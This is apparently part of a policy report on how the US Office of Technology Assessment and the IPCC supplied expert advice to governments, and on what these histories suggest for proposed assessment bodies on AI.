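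The final law created a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The chair alternated between the chambers, and the board appointed OTA's director. The parties had equal seats regardless of which held the majority, so neither could direct the office alone. An advisory council included ten outside experts, but the board largely ignored it. Kunkle recounts that the board approved the first study without waiting for the council to meet, and that the council's chairman, the physicist Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

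OTA could require executive agencies to give it information, and its board could issue subpoenas. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to judge technologies from other people's evidence. AI safety institutes, by contrast, can test models themselves.

### From request to report

Only a committee chair, the board or the director could request a study. A chair could also do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board then decided which studies to authorise. Graves and Schuman (2020) write in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that OTA got many more requests than it could take on.

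Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for its last decade, so each project relied heavily on contractors, who helped define its scope from the start. An advisory panel brought together experts and interested groups who disagreed with each other, and outside reviewers checked the work. A full assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. By the early 1990s, a typical one cost about $500,000 in direct expenses (Tudor and Warner, 2019, *The Congressional Futures Office*).

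The board approved reports before release, but its members didn't negotiate the text the way governments do with the summaries of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. A finished report went to the committee that had asked for it and usually to the public, unless it contained national security secrets. OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was much smaller.

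OTA's reports set out options and the likely effects of each, but didn't recommend one. The reason was partly political. At the first joint meeting of the board and the advisory council, Representative Charles Mosher warned that Congress "would immediately rebel" if the office seemed to be making policy. There was also a good argument for leaving the choice to Congress. Experts can estimate what each option would cost and achieve, but choosing between them means weighing one group's interests against another's, which is what voters elect legislators to do. Jon Peha, an engineering professor whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, thought that members often wanted a trustworthy account of their options without being told what to do. Brookings' *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment* seems to be mistaken in stating that the old office gave recommendations.

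Even without recommendations, the reports involved judgment, because OTA had to decide which options and which harms to include. The policy scholar Richard Sclove later criticised OTA for giving the misleading impression that such analysis can be objective. The format also makes OTA's influence hard to trace, because when a report lists four options, almost any law will resemble one of them. A specific recommendation would at least give researchers something to compare with the law Congress passed.

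### Neutrality as a survival strategy

OTA did not start out neutral. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by 1977 its first director, Daddario, and the Republican vice chair of its board had both left, Congress had cut its budget, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of seizing control of it. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The second director, Russell Peterson, wanted more independence and drew up his own list of priorities for study. Congress disliked this, and Peterson left after about a year.

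John Gibbons, a physicist, took over OTA in 1979. He surveyed committees each year on what they needed, ended the cost overruns, and kept OTA out of partisan fights, while the board stepped back from hiring and from choosing advisory panels. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

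The political scientist Bruce Bimber offers an explanation for this change in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*. He argues that whether experts become partisan depends on the structure of the institution they serve, rather than, as is commonly thought, on how close they are to politicians. An adviser to a president has one client, who values loyalty and can dismiss advisers who don't show it. OTA had dozens of clients, in two parties and two chambers, and many of them could damage it. If it helped one side win an argument, it made an enemy who might control its budget after the next election. Neutrality was therefore OTA's safest strategy, whatever its staff privately believed.

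The early history mostly fits this explanation. OTA lost funding when it seemed to work for Kennedy. Kunkle recounts that it was nearly abolished under Peterson, when it tried to set its own agenda. It recovered under Gibbons by serving committees without taking sides. But the board had the same balanced structure in 1977 as in 1985, so structure alone can't explain the change. The structure gave OTA a strong reason to be neutral, but it took a crisis and a new director for OTA to act on it.

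*The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), an essay in the libertarian online magazine Cato Unbound, argues that OTA's strategy of neutrality left it with few enemies but also no constituency willing to fight for it. The essay quotes Bimber's observation that OTA had a less formalised role in making policy than Congress's other support agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of bills, and committees would notice within days if it stopped, whereas Congress could go on legislating without OTA's reports.

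### Three studies and their effects

Of OTA's studies, its first, on generic drugs, seems to have had the most direct link to industry. Kennedy's health subcommittee had heard contradictory testimony from drug manufacturers and government experts about whether generics could replace branded medicines, and asked OTA to settle the question. The request shows that a legislator facing a dispute wanted an independent answer, but not that the answer changed how companies made or sold drugs.

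OTA's study of lie detectors is the better example of analysis that preceded a binding law. In 1983, after the Reagan administration proposed wider polygraph testing of federal employees, OTA reviewed the research on the tests. It found some evidence that they detect deception better than chance in investigations of specific incidents, but very little research to support using them to screen staff. Screening is harder because few of the people tested have done anything wrong. If 10 of 1,000 employees are dishonest, a test that catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people would flag 9 dishonest employees and 99 honest ones.

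Five years later, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. The law stops most private employers from using lie detectors on job applicants, and lets them test existing staff only in limited cases, such as the investigation of a theft. This follows OTA's distinction between screening and specific incidents, which is some evidence that the review mattered. But the law exempts government employers, whose plans had prompted the review. Many states had already restricted these tests, and trade unions and civil liberties groups were campaigning for a federal law. OTA probably gave these campaigners a scientific case that their opponents found hard to dismiss. It is much less likely that the law depended on the review.

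OTA's work on missile defence angered the Reagan administration. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles that critics called Star Wars. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter that was sceptical of the technology. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and the administration claimed that it exposed defence secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three other analysts to review it, and they commended it and advised against withdrawing it.

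OTA refused to take the paper out of print, and the Federation of American Scientists treats this refusal as the test of its independence. In a 1984 critique that otherwise praised OTA's quality control, the conservative Heritage Foundation called the evidence that some OTA staff opposed the programme "clear and compelling", and described the three reviewers as unsympathetic to strategic defence. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later defended OTA, saying it had reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed because that was plainly the case.

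The administration's reaction is evidence that the paper mattered in the debate, since officials seldom try to suppress a report they expect to be ignored, but it doesn't show that the paper changed the programme's budget or design. Because OTA belonged to Congress, its staff and money didn't depend on the president, and the Pentagon could only ask it to withdraw the paper. An agency inside the executive branch would have found it harder to refuse that request.

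Graves and Schuman also make a broader claim, that OTA's reviews of government technology programmes helped save taxpayers many times its own budget. This is plausible, since cancelling one weapon or computer system could save enough to fund OTA for years. But we can credit OTA with the saving only if we know Congress would have spent the money without its reviews, and auditors, budget officials and rival contractors were often arguing against the same projects.

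### The closure in 1995

OTA's appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, still under 1% of what Congress spent on itself. In the 1994 elections Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, after campaigning to cut wasteful spending and shrink Congress's staff. The following year they gave OTA only enough money to close down.

Critics had made three main charges against OTA since the 1970s, most often that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often came well after Congress had made the decision. Defenders answered that OTA also gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda while a study was under way, and Holt argued that many of the reports were still useful decades later. These replies are fair, but they don't fully answer Walker, because members can't use a full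 assessment that arrives after they vote.

Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, argued that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. He admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but thought the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, later renamed the Government Accountability Office) could do the same work. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had sat on OTA's board since 1987, disagreed. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes a speech in which Grassley pointed out that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, against 4% of GAO's, and that GAO relied on OTA's work for the science in its own studies. Later events mostly support Grassley, because GAO eventually had to build a new team to do what Packard thought it could already do.

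The charge of bias is harder to judge. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so most committee chairs who could request a study were Democrats, and even fair answers to their questions would have reflected Democratic interests. A board with equal numbers from each party could only partly correct for this. Still, Grassley, a conservative with no obvious reason to protect a liberal agency, called OTA "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress".

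Graves and Schuman argue that the cut was mainly symbolic. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted to abolish one of Congress's own agencies before demanding deeper cuts from the executive branch, and OTA was the easiest to abolish. Resentment over missile defence and suspicion of the staff's politics contributed less, and none of the three charges seems to have decided the matter. The best evidence for this reading is that a Heritage Foundation representative told appropriators in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work" but still argued for ending it.

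The Federation of American Scientists also attributes the closure to how few members ever used OTA. OTA had more requests than it could handle, but they came from a small group of powerful members. Tudor and Warner cite research finding that about a quarter of its studies went to committees whose chairs sat on its own board. Hundreds of other members got little from OTA and would not miss it. Gingrich wanted to close an agency for symbolic reasons, and this narrow demand explains why it was OTA.

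OTA's defenders tried to save it. One plan would have moved its work to the Congressional Research Service, cut 50 of its 190 jobs, and reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Research Service, opposed the plan, and Senate appropriators warned that the merger would harm the Research Service. The plan failed. But Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law and could reopen if Congress funded it and appointed a board.

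### What GAO's technology team replaced

OTA's closure is only one possible reason for Congress's later failures to act on technology. Brookings notes that Congress shut OTA just as the internet was spreading, and that problems such as spam, lost privacy and market concentration followed with little oversight. But Congress was also losing expertise elsewhere. Tudor and Warner report that between 1985 and 2015 staff numbers fell by 29% at the Congressional Research Service, 41% at GAO and 35% on congressional committees. The missing laws may also have had more to do with party conflict or industry lobbying than with missing reports, so Congress might have done nothing even if OTA had warned it in 1998 what online tracking would lead to.

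Congress later rebuilt part of the office it had called redundant, which is better evidence of the loss. At first it turned more often to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, but it soon used them no more than before. In 2001 Congress gave GAO up to $500,000 for a trial technology assessment, which became a study of biometrics for border security. GAO produced 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. By 2026 the team had more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

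The team has replaced a good part of OTA's output. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published nearly 40 technology assessments since 2019, along with two-page explainers on subjects such as AI agents, and that it advised members and staff directly. This service is faster than OTA's long reports were.

GAO has no equivalent of OTA's board, where members of both parties chose the studies and so had a reason to defend them. GAO is also mainly an auditor, and most of its work reviews how agencies have spent money. In 2019 a Senate aide working on facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO had agreed to a study but would need six to eight months just to staff it, "So I'm doing my own research for now." The GAO team was in its first year then and may be quicker now. An independent review the same year found gaps in what GAO and the Congressional Research Service offered, including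 short and medium-term reports and personal advice. It recommended strengthening both agencies and creating a separate advisory office. Takano (2024), in testimony to House appropriators, said that Congress had strengthened the agencies but had not created the office.

The team is also vulnerable to cuts aimed at GAO as a whole. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, and the agency's head warned that this would force it to curtail its work on science and technology. This is a risk of housing technical advice in a larger agency that politicians may attack for other reasons.

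### AI as the argument for revival

Attempts to bring OTA back began well before the present concern about AI. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for it, but the final spending law left it out. A House bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology had 51 co-sponsors in that Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. Only one co-sponsor, among the first 51, was a Republican. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again.

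By 2026 AI had become the main argument for reviving OTA. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) called for rebuilding Congress's technical staff, and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) made a similar case the following month. In 2019 Tudor and Warner had argued that simply reinstating OTA was not an appropriate solution. At the end of October 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a new bill, H.R. 10946, with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, who has also drafted a framework for governing frontier AI. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that about two months remained in the session to pass it.

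Supporters of reviving OTA make two main arguments from AI, one about speed and the other about independence. Daniel Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, argues in its *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that AI is changing the assumptions behind policy faster than policymakers can build expertise. On independence, Transformer reports that company briefings fill the gap when congressional offices lack technical staff, and that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment* (2025), thinks OTA's great value was that it advised Congress early, before special interests had grown "like barnacles" around a technology.

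The argument from independence is the stronger of the two. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that Congress may regulate, and a legislator without other advisers can't easily tell what a company briefing leaves out. The argument from speed also counts against OTA's old design, because developers may release several new models during an 18-month study. *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (Blair, 2021) proposes that good advice should be authoritative, objective, independent, relevant, useful and timely. By its last years OTA probably did well on the first three. It was weakest on timeliness, which AI makes much harder to achieve.

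The 2026 bill tries to fix this by requiring the new office to answer questions within two weeks. That would help a member facing a vote, but two weeks is too short for the panels of opposing experts and outside review that earned OTA its reputation, so the office would need to do longer studies as well. The quick answers would also resemble the work of the Congressional Research Service, inviting the old criticism that the office duplicates what other agencies do. The bill lets the office take scientists on leave from industry for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge of AI, but would weaken the office's claim to independence unless it kept them away from matters involving their employers.

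The bill does not specify a budget. The most recent request was for $6 million, while OTA's final budget was worth about $45 million in 2026 money. Zach Graves, who co-wrote the 2020 study, told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. With $6 million, the new office could employ at most a few dozen people to advise 535 members of Congress on AI and every other technology.

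## The case for shared scientific assessment: the IPCC and its imitators in AI

The Office of Technology Assessment advised a single legislature, and members could ignore its reports with little consequence. Supporters of shared scientific assessment want scientists to write a statement of the evidence and many governments to agree to it. They argue that this statement shapes how governments and firms act, because a government that has agreed to it can't easily claim later that the problem is unproven. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies created in 1988 to assess what is known about climate change.

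Treaty negotiators, companies and judges have all used the IPCC's findings, although it does no research of its own and can't make anyone cut emissions. It has clearly shaped the climate debate, but its effect on binding law is less consistent and its effect on emissions is hard to see. A dispute among its member governments now threatens its work. Two newer projects, the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel on AI, copy parts of the IPCC's design.

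### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC published six full assessments between 1990 and 2023, along with special reports on narrower subjects. In each assessment, one working group covers the physical science of climate change, a second covers its impacts and how to adapt to them, and a third covers ways to limit it.

According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, work on a report begins with scoping, in which experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the panel's scientific leadership draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to proceed, and agree on the outline, schedule and budget. Arguments can start at this stage. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, based on observation of the panel's meetings from 2014 to 2022, reports that governments have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in an outline, in part because oil producers wanted to divert attention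 from the main causes of warming.

Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors. The scientific leaders of each working group choose among the nominees for expertise, while considering gender, region and the mix of newcomers and veterans. The IPCC doesn't pay the authors.

The authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. The authors then revise it and add a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Experts and governments comment on this second version, and governments comment on the summary once more before the final meeting. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have considered every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' replies. For the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the authors first met in March 2017 and went through three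 drafts and 42,000 comments before governments approved the summary in October 2018, according to Deceleration's *In-depth*. This took about 19 months, close to the Office of Technology Assessment's average for a full study, although the IPCC had far more reviewers.

IPCC authors must also use a fixed vocabulary to state how sure they are. They rate confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. When they can put a probability on a result, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Without these definitions, a cautious official could take "likely" to mean barely more than even odds, and a campaigner near certainty.

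Finally, governments endorse the report at three levels (IPCC, 2024). They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers line by line, *adopt* the longer synthesis report section by section, and *accept* the full chapters as a whole, without negotiating their text. They therefore bargain over a few dozen pages and leave the rest, often more than a thousand, to the scientists.

Approval usually takes a week. Delegates discuss each sentence in a plenary session, with the authors on the podium. If a few countries object, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which can meet for days. Any wording they agree on goes back to the plenary. If they can't agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. Authors can resist a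 change that the underlying chapters don't support. De Pryck writes that the panel would face severe criticism if it altered a statement without the authors' consent.

### What governments get from approving the text

The main benefit of government approval is that it gives governments ownership of the findings. In 2009 the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, reminded a UN summit that "all the governments of the world – your own governments – approved of this report". Once governments have approved a summary, they are generally expected not to question it in the UN climate talks. A delegate who doubted that humans were warming the planet would be contradicting a text their own government had accepted.

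Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine IPCC contributors for *A Model at its Limits* (2025), and suggest that this consensus among governments is arguably a bigger achievement than the scientific synthesis. They credit the first assessment, in 1990, with a decisive role in creating the UN climate convention two years later, and say that the fifth triggered the Paris Agreement of 2015. These claims are probably somewhat too strong, because the governments that set up the IPCC were already considering a treaty, and the 2015 deal also needed the United States and China to agree. But the reports did make it much harder to dispute that warming was real and human-caused, which left negotiators to argue about who should do what.

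A government can still approve a text without endorsing all of it. After the 2018 report, the United States had the meeting's record state that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report, because they feared others would use it to demand stronger action. Approval makes a finding awkward to deny, but a government that denies it anyway loses little.

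### What approval costs

Government approval makes the process slower and the reports more cautious. It was difficult from the start. When the IPCC's first chairman, Bert Bolin, wrote a synthesis of the 1990 reports, governments would not approve it, and *Politics of approval* describes how the final version came from "cobbling together" long extracts from the working groups' texts. In 2014 governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income, because it could have affected how the Paris negotiations divided responsibilities among countries. Some authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. During talks on a more recent synthesis, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced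 the Final Text*.

Authors do have some power in these fights. The philosopher John Broome, a lead author, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but the authors threatened to resign, which "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative". De Pryck also finds that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some bring abstract statements closer to political reality.

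Because a summary must match its chapters, a government will find it much harder to insert a false claim than to have a true one removed. An approved summary is therefore a good guide to what the evidence supports, but it may leave out what its authors thought most worth saying.

Some of the caution comes from the scientists themselves. Bremer and Wagner's interviewees said that the IPCC tends to summarize many climate models and leave out the extreme results, or "tails". This can mislead people who manage risks. For example, if nine of ten equally credible models predicted damage of $1 billion and the tenth predicted $20 billion, expected damage would be $2.9 billion, about 70% of it from the outlier. A summary that left out the outlier would report $1 billion.

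### From a model pathway to company targets

In the Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC what 1.5°C would involve. The IPCC's *Headline statements* (2018) report that in model pathways that keep to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, meaning people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. The middle half of the pathways had cuts of between 40% and 60% by 2030.

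The finding describes what would happen to emissions if the world met the target. It is not an instruction to any country or company to cut them by 45%, and any such requirement has to come from someone other than the IPCC. Under the IPCC's rule, its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, much as the Office of Technology Assessment listed options without choosing one.

For companies, that was often the Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit that checks corporate climate targets and has approved them for thousands of companies. Under its standard method, a company aiming to help limit warming to 1.5°C reduces its emissions each year by 4.2% of their starting level, or 42% between 2020 and 2030. A global average doesn't determine how to divide the work among companies, and under this method most should cut by the same percentage, however hard it is for them.

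This is good evidence of voluntary adoption, but a company can drop a target more easily than it set one. In 2024 the initiative withdrew recognition from more than 200 companies' pledges because the companies had missed the deadline for submitting detailed targets, which broke no law. Shell, which had promised net zero by 2050, also broke no law that year when it weakened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells and abandoned its 2035 target.

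### Dutch courts and the IPCC's numbers

Lawsuits in the Netherlands have tested whether courts will enforce IPCC figures, first against the state and then against Shell. De Pryck notes that civil society groups increasingly use the IPCC's summaries as legal evidence because governments have approved them.

In the first case, the environmental foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch state for doing too little. The Supreme Court ruled in December 2019 that the state had to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% by 2020, compared with 1990. It held that the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights require states to take preventive measures against dangerous climate change, as Houthoff's *The Hague Court of Appeal denies all claims in climate case* (2025) explains. The 25% came from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which gave a range of 25% to 40% for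 developed countries as a group. The state accepted the IPCC's account of the danger and argued about what the law obliged it to do. Urgenda didn't have to prove climate science in court because the state had already endorsed it, which is the advantage that supporters of approval promise.

The range, however, appeared in a chapter of the 2007 report that governments had not negotiated line by line. It gained much of its authority afterwards, when governments repeatedly referred to it in decisions at the UN climate talks. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of pandemic lockdowns.

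The environmental group Milieudefensie then sued Shell. On 26 May 2021 the District Court of The Hague ordered the company to cut its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030, according to Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024). The order came within three years of the IPCC's conditional finding about the whole world, and the legal commentary *Milieudefensie et al v Royal Dutch Shell* notes that the court derived its temperature targets from IPCC reports.

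The court applied the IPCC's 45% cut to 2019 emissions instead of 2010 emissions. If global emissions rose by 10% between those years, cutting them to 45% below the 2010 level would mean halving them from the 2019 level. The court therefore required a somewhat smaller cut from Shell than the global pathway did. It also assumed that an oil company should follow the world average, which the IPCC had never claimed.

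On 12 November 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned the order. Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains that the court agreed Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, based on human rights and an unwritten standard of care in Dutch law. But the court declined to set a percentage. Most of the emissions at issue come from customers burning the fuel that Shell sells, and the judges found no sufficient scientific agreement on how much a single company in Shell's position should cut them. They also doubted that an order would help the climate, since Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and competitors would take over that trade.

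Milieudefensie treats the ruling as a basis for new lawsuits because the duty survived, and appealed to the Supreme Court in 2025. Judges could still find that a company with no serious plan has breached the duty, but a duty with no numerical target gives a board little to plan around. The courts probably ruled differently in the two cases because of what the IPCC had written. Its 2007 range was for a group of countries that included the Netherlands, while the 2018 pathway had no figure for oil companies, and the appeal judges were unwilling to invent one.

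### Rising emissions and a stalled panel

The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world emitted a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025, roughly two-thirds more than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Emissions might have grown faster without the IPCC's reports, but nearly universal agreement on the science has not prevented a large failure to act on it.

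Bremer and Wagner report that some IPCC contributors think the physical science group has finished its job, and resent doing so much unpaid work that has little effect on policy. Others want permission to say which policies the evidence supports. In 2022 a group of researchers went further and declared the contract between climate science and society broken. Bremer and Wagner call this an "identity crisis", though they describe their study as a pilot and admit that the sample leans towards senior men from the Global North. Their interviews show that experienced authors hold these doubts, but not how common the doubts are.

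The proposal to let authors prescribe policies carries a large risk. Governments approve the summaries partly because the summaries leave policy choices to them. If a summary recommended a carbon tax, governments that opposed the tax would have a reason to fight the science as well.

In a memorandum on 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other international bodies. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision explains that the IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer taking part. The US had already stopped before the announcement. In March 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. It also made no contribution that year and nominated no authors for the current assessment, and NASA ended its contract to support the working group on mitigation.

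American scientists have largely stayed involved. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors at US institutions. Universities and other groups nominated them, and philanthropists are helping with the travel costs that a government would normally pay. US funding is harder to replace, because the country has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or roughly $67 million. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut funding in 2017, but this time they haven't covered the gap. In March 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, reported a warning that the trust fund would soon run out if spending kept exceeding contributions.

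The more immediate problem is that governments can't agree when to publish the next assessment. Many want all three working group reports in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the loudest in wanting the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Governments had agreed the schedules for the previous two assessments with little difficulty. In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, a former author calls the opposition a "clear tactic" to make the science matter less in climate decisions.

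There is also a reasonable case for going slower. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, which would leave less than three years for the work. Even the fastest of the four schedules under discussion would publish only the physical science report before that phase ends, in May 2028. The other two reports would follow in July and September, before the political conclusions at the end of the year.

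Early on 4 December 2026, governments agreed the IPCC's budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable for its seventh assessment report until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, describing the announcement as "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

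The rules that give governments ownership of IPCC reports also let a few governments hold up the whole process. For more than 30 years this risk was tolerable because nearly every government wanted the reports published.

### Two assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. It began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads it. His team for the first full edition, in early 2025, had 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so an AI safety institute is partly responsible for the report.

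The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Volunteer scientists, nominated mainly by governments and observer organisations | 96 experts for the 2025 edition | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity |
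| Role of governments | Agree the outline and schedule, and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but have no veto | Appoint the members through the General Assembly, but don't negotiate the text |
| Publication | A full assessment every five to eight years, and special reports | Full editions in early 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | A summary report every year |
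| Use so far | Treaties, company targets and court rulings | A common reference for officials and researchers | Too new to judge |

Both AI projects are faster than the IPCC because neither has copied its most distinctive feature, line-by-line approval by governments. The International AI Safety Report had two updates and a second full edition within about a year of the first, while the IPCC has still not agreed on a publication date after nearly three years. But no government has had to accept any particular sentence in the AI report, so disowning one would not be especially awkward.

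*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes three tasks: generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it shows. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but finds that nobody is working to form a consensus. The report can record that experts disagree about, say, how soon AI could do most human work, but it has no process for settling the question or establishing how many experts hold each view.

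So far the report has mostly had the weakest grade of influence, setting the agenda. Officials and researchers cite it, and 30 countries supported it, but there is little sign yet that it has changed a law or a developer's conduct. It makes no policy recommendations and gives no figure like the IPCC's 45%, which is simple enough for a company to adopt or a claimant to use in court. This may reflect the state of the field, since the 2024 interim edition described scientific understanding of general-purpose AI's workings, capabilities and effects as "very limited".

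### Who should sign an AI assessment

People who want governments to approve an AI assessment can point to the IPCC. De Pryck considers government approval one of the main reasons policymakers see the IPCC as legitimate, and the UN's biodiversity panel has adopted the same procedure. A UN process would also include the many countries that have neither a frontier developer nor an AI safety institute and otherwise have little say in how others describe the risks.

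If a handful of governments can hold up the IPCC's climate reports after six successful assessments, a handful could probably deadlock a new AI body with no track record. The countries that host the leading AI companies would have the strongest motive to soften its findings, as oil producers have had in the IPCC.

Others put independence and speed first. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article that the OECD published in late 2024, argues that the biggest challenge is time. The IPCC took nearly a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report, but when the article appeared, some people in the industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. The article supports a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative to divide the work between two bodies. Under the proposal, the UN would take as long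 as it needed to build agreement among governments on broad policy questions, while a separate independent body would report more often on extreme risks and pass its findings to the UN. The proposal discusses the OECD, a network of AI safety institutes and the International Science Council as possible hosts, without clearly favouring any of them.

This division seems sensible, and the two existing projects already resemble it. Its weakness is the handover from the independent body to the UN process. If the independent body finds something alarming and the UN takes two years to discuss it, the quick report will have only its own authority during the period that matters.

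Bommasani would have scientists form a consensus through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. The process would borrow from the IPCC's working groups, with reasoned agreement instead of votes, a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, and room for dissenting views. Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that they need to agree only where they can, and should describe their remaining disagreements honestly. This is a fair answer, since the IPCC does the same.

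Industry influence is a harder problem for this plan. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS relies heavily on AI companies for money and that many of its participants work for them, but thinks the conference can manage this conflict much as it manages conflicts in peer review. That comparison is too optimistic. A reviewer with a tie to one paper can be replaced, but if a large share of a field works for companies with a stake in the conclusion, there may be too few independent experts to replace them. The companies also keep much of the relevant evidence private, a problem the IPCC seldom had.

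The United States opposes the UN panel and was one of two countries to vote against appointing its members. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Bommasani thought at the time that President Trump's remarks to the UN that month might jeopardise the panel's role.

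The Dutch cases suggest that the objection has some basis, even though a panel that only writes reports controls nothing. The IPCC also only wrote reports, and a Dutch court based its 2021 order against Shell on one of the IPCC's figures. A government that wants its AI developers free of such constraints has a reason to oppose an official assessment before anyone can cite it.

People who aren't hostile to regulation may also object to an AI panel. A formal consensus in a young field could give official backing to views that turn out to be wrong, and the slow procedures that make an assessment credible would also make it slow to correct. Frequent updates and plain statements about what is unknown reduce this danger but don't remove it, because ministers and journalists tend to remember a headline finding and forget its confidence rating.

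Line-by-line approval in a plenary session may matter less than both its supporters and its critics think. The range in the Urgenda case gained legal weight without such approval, because governments kept citing it. An independent AI report could acquire authority in the same way if governments wrote its findings into their agreements, purchasing rules or laws. The findings would need to be specific enough to cite, and it would need to be clear whether they apply to a country, an industry or a single developer.

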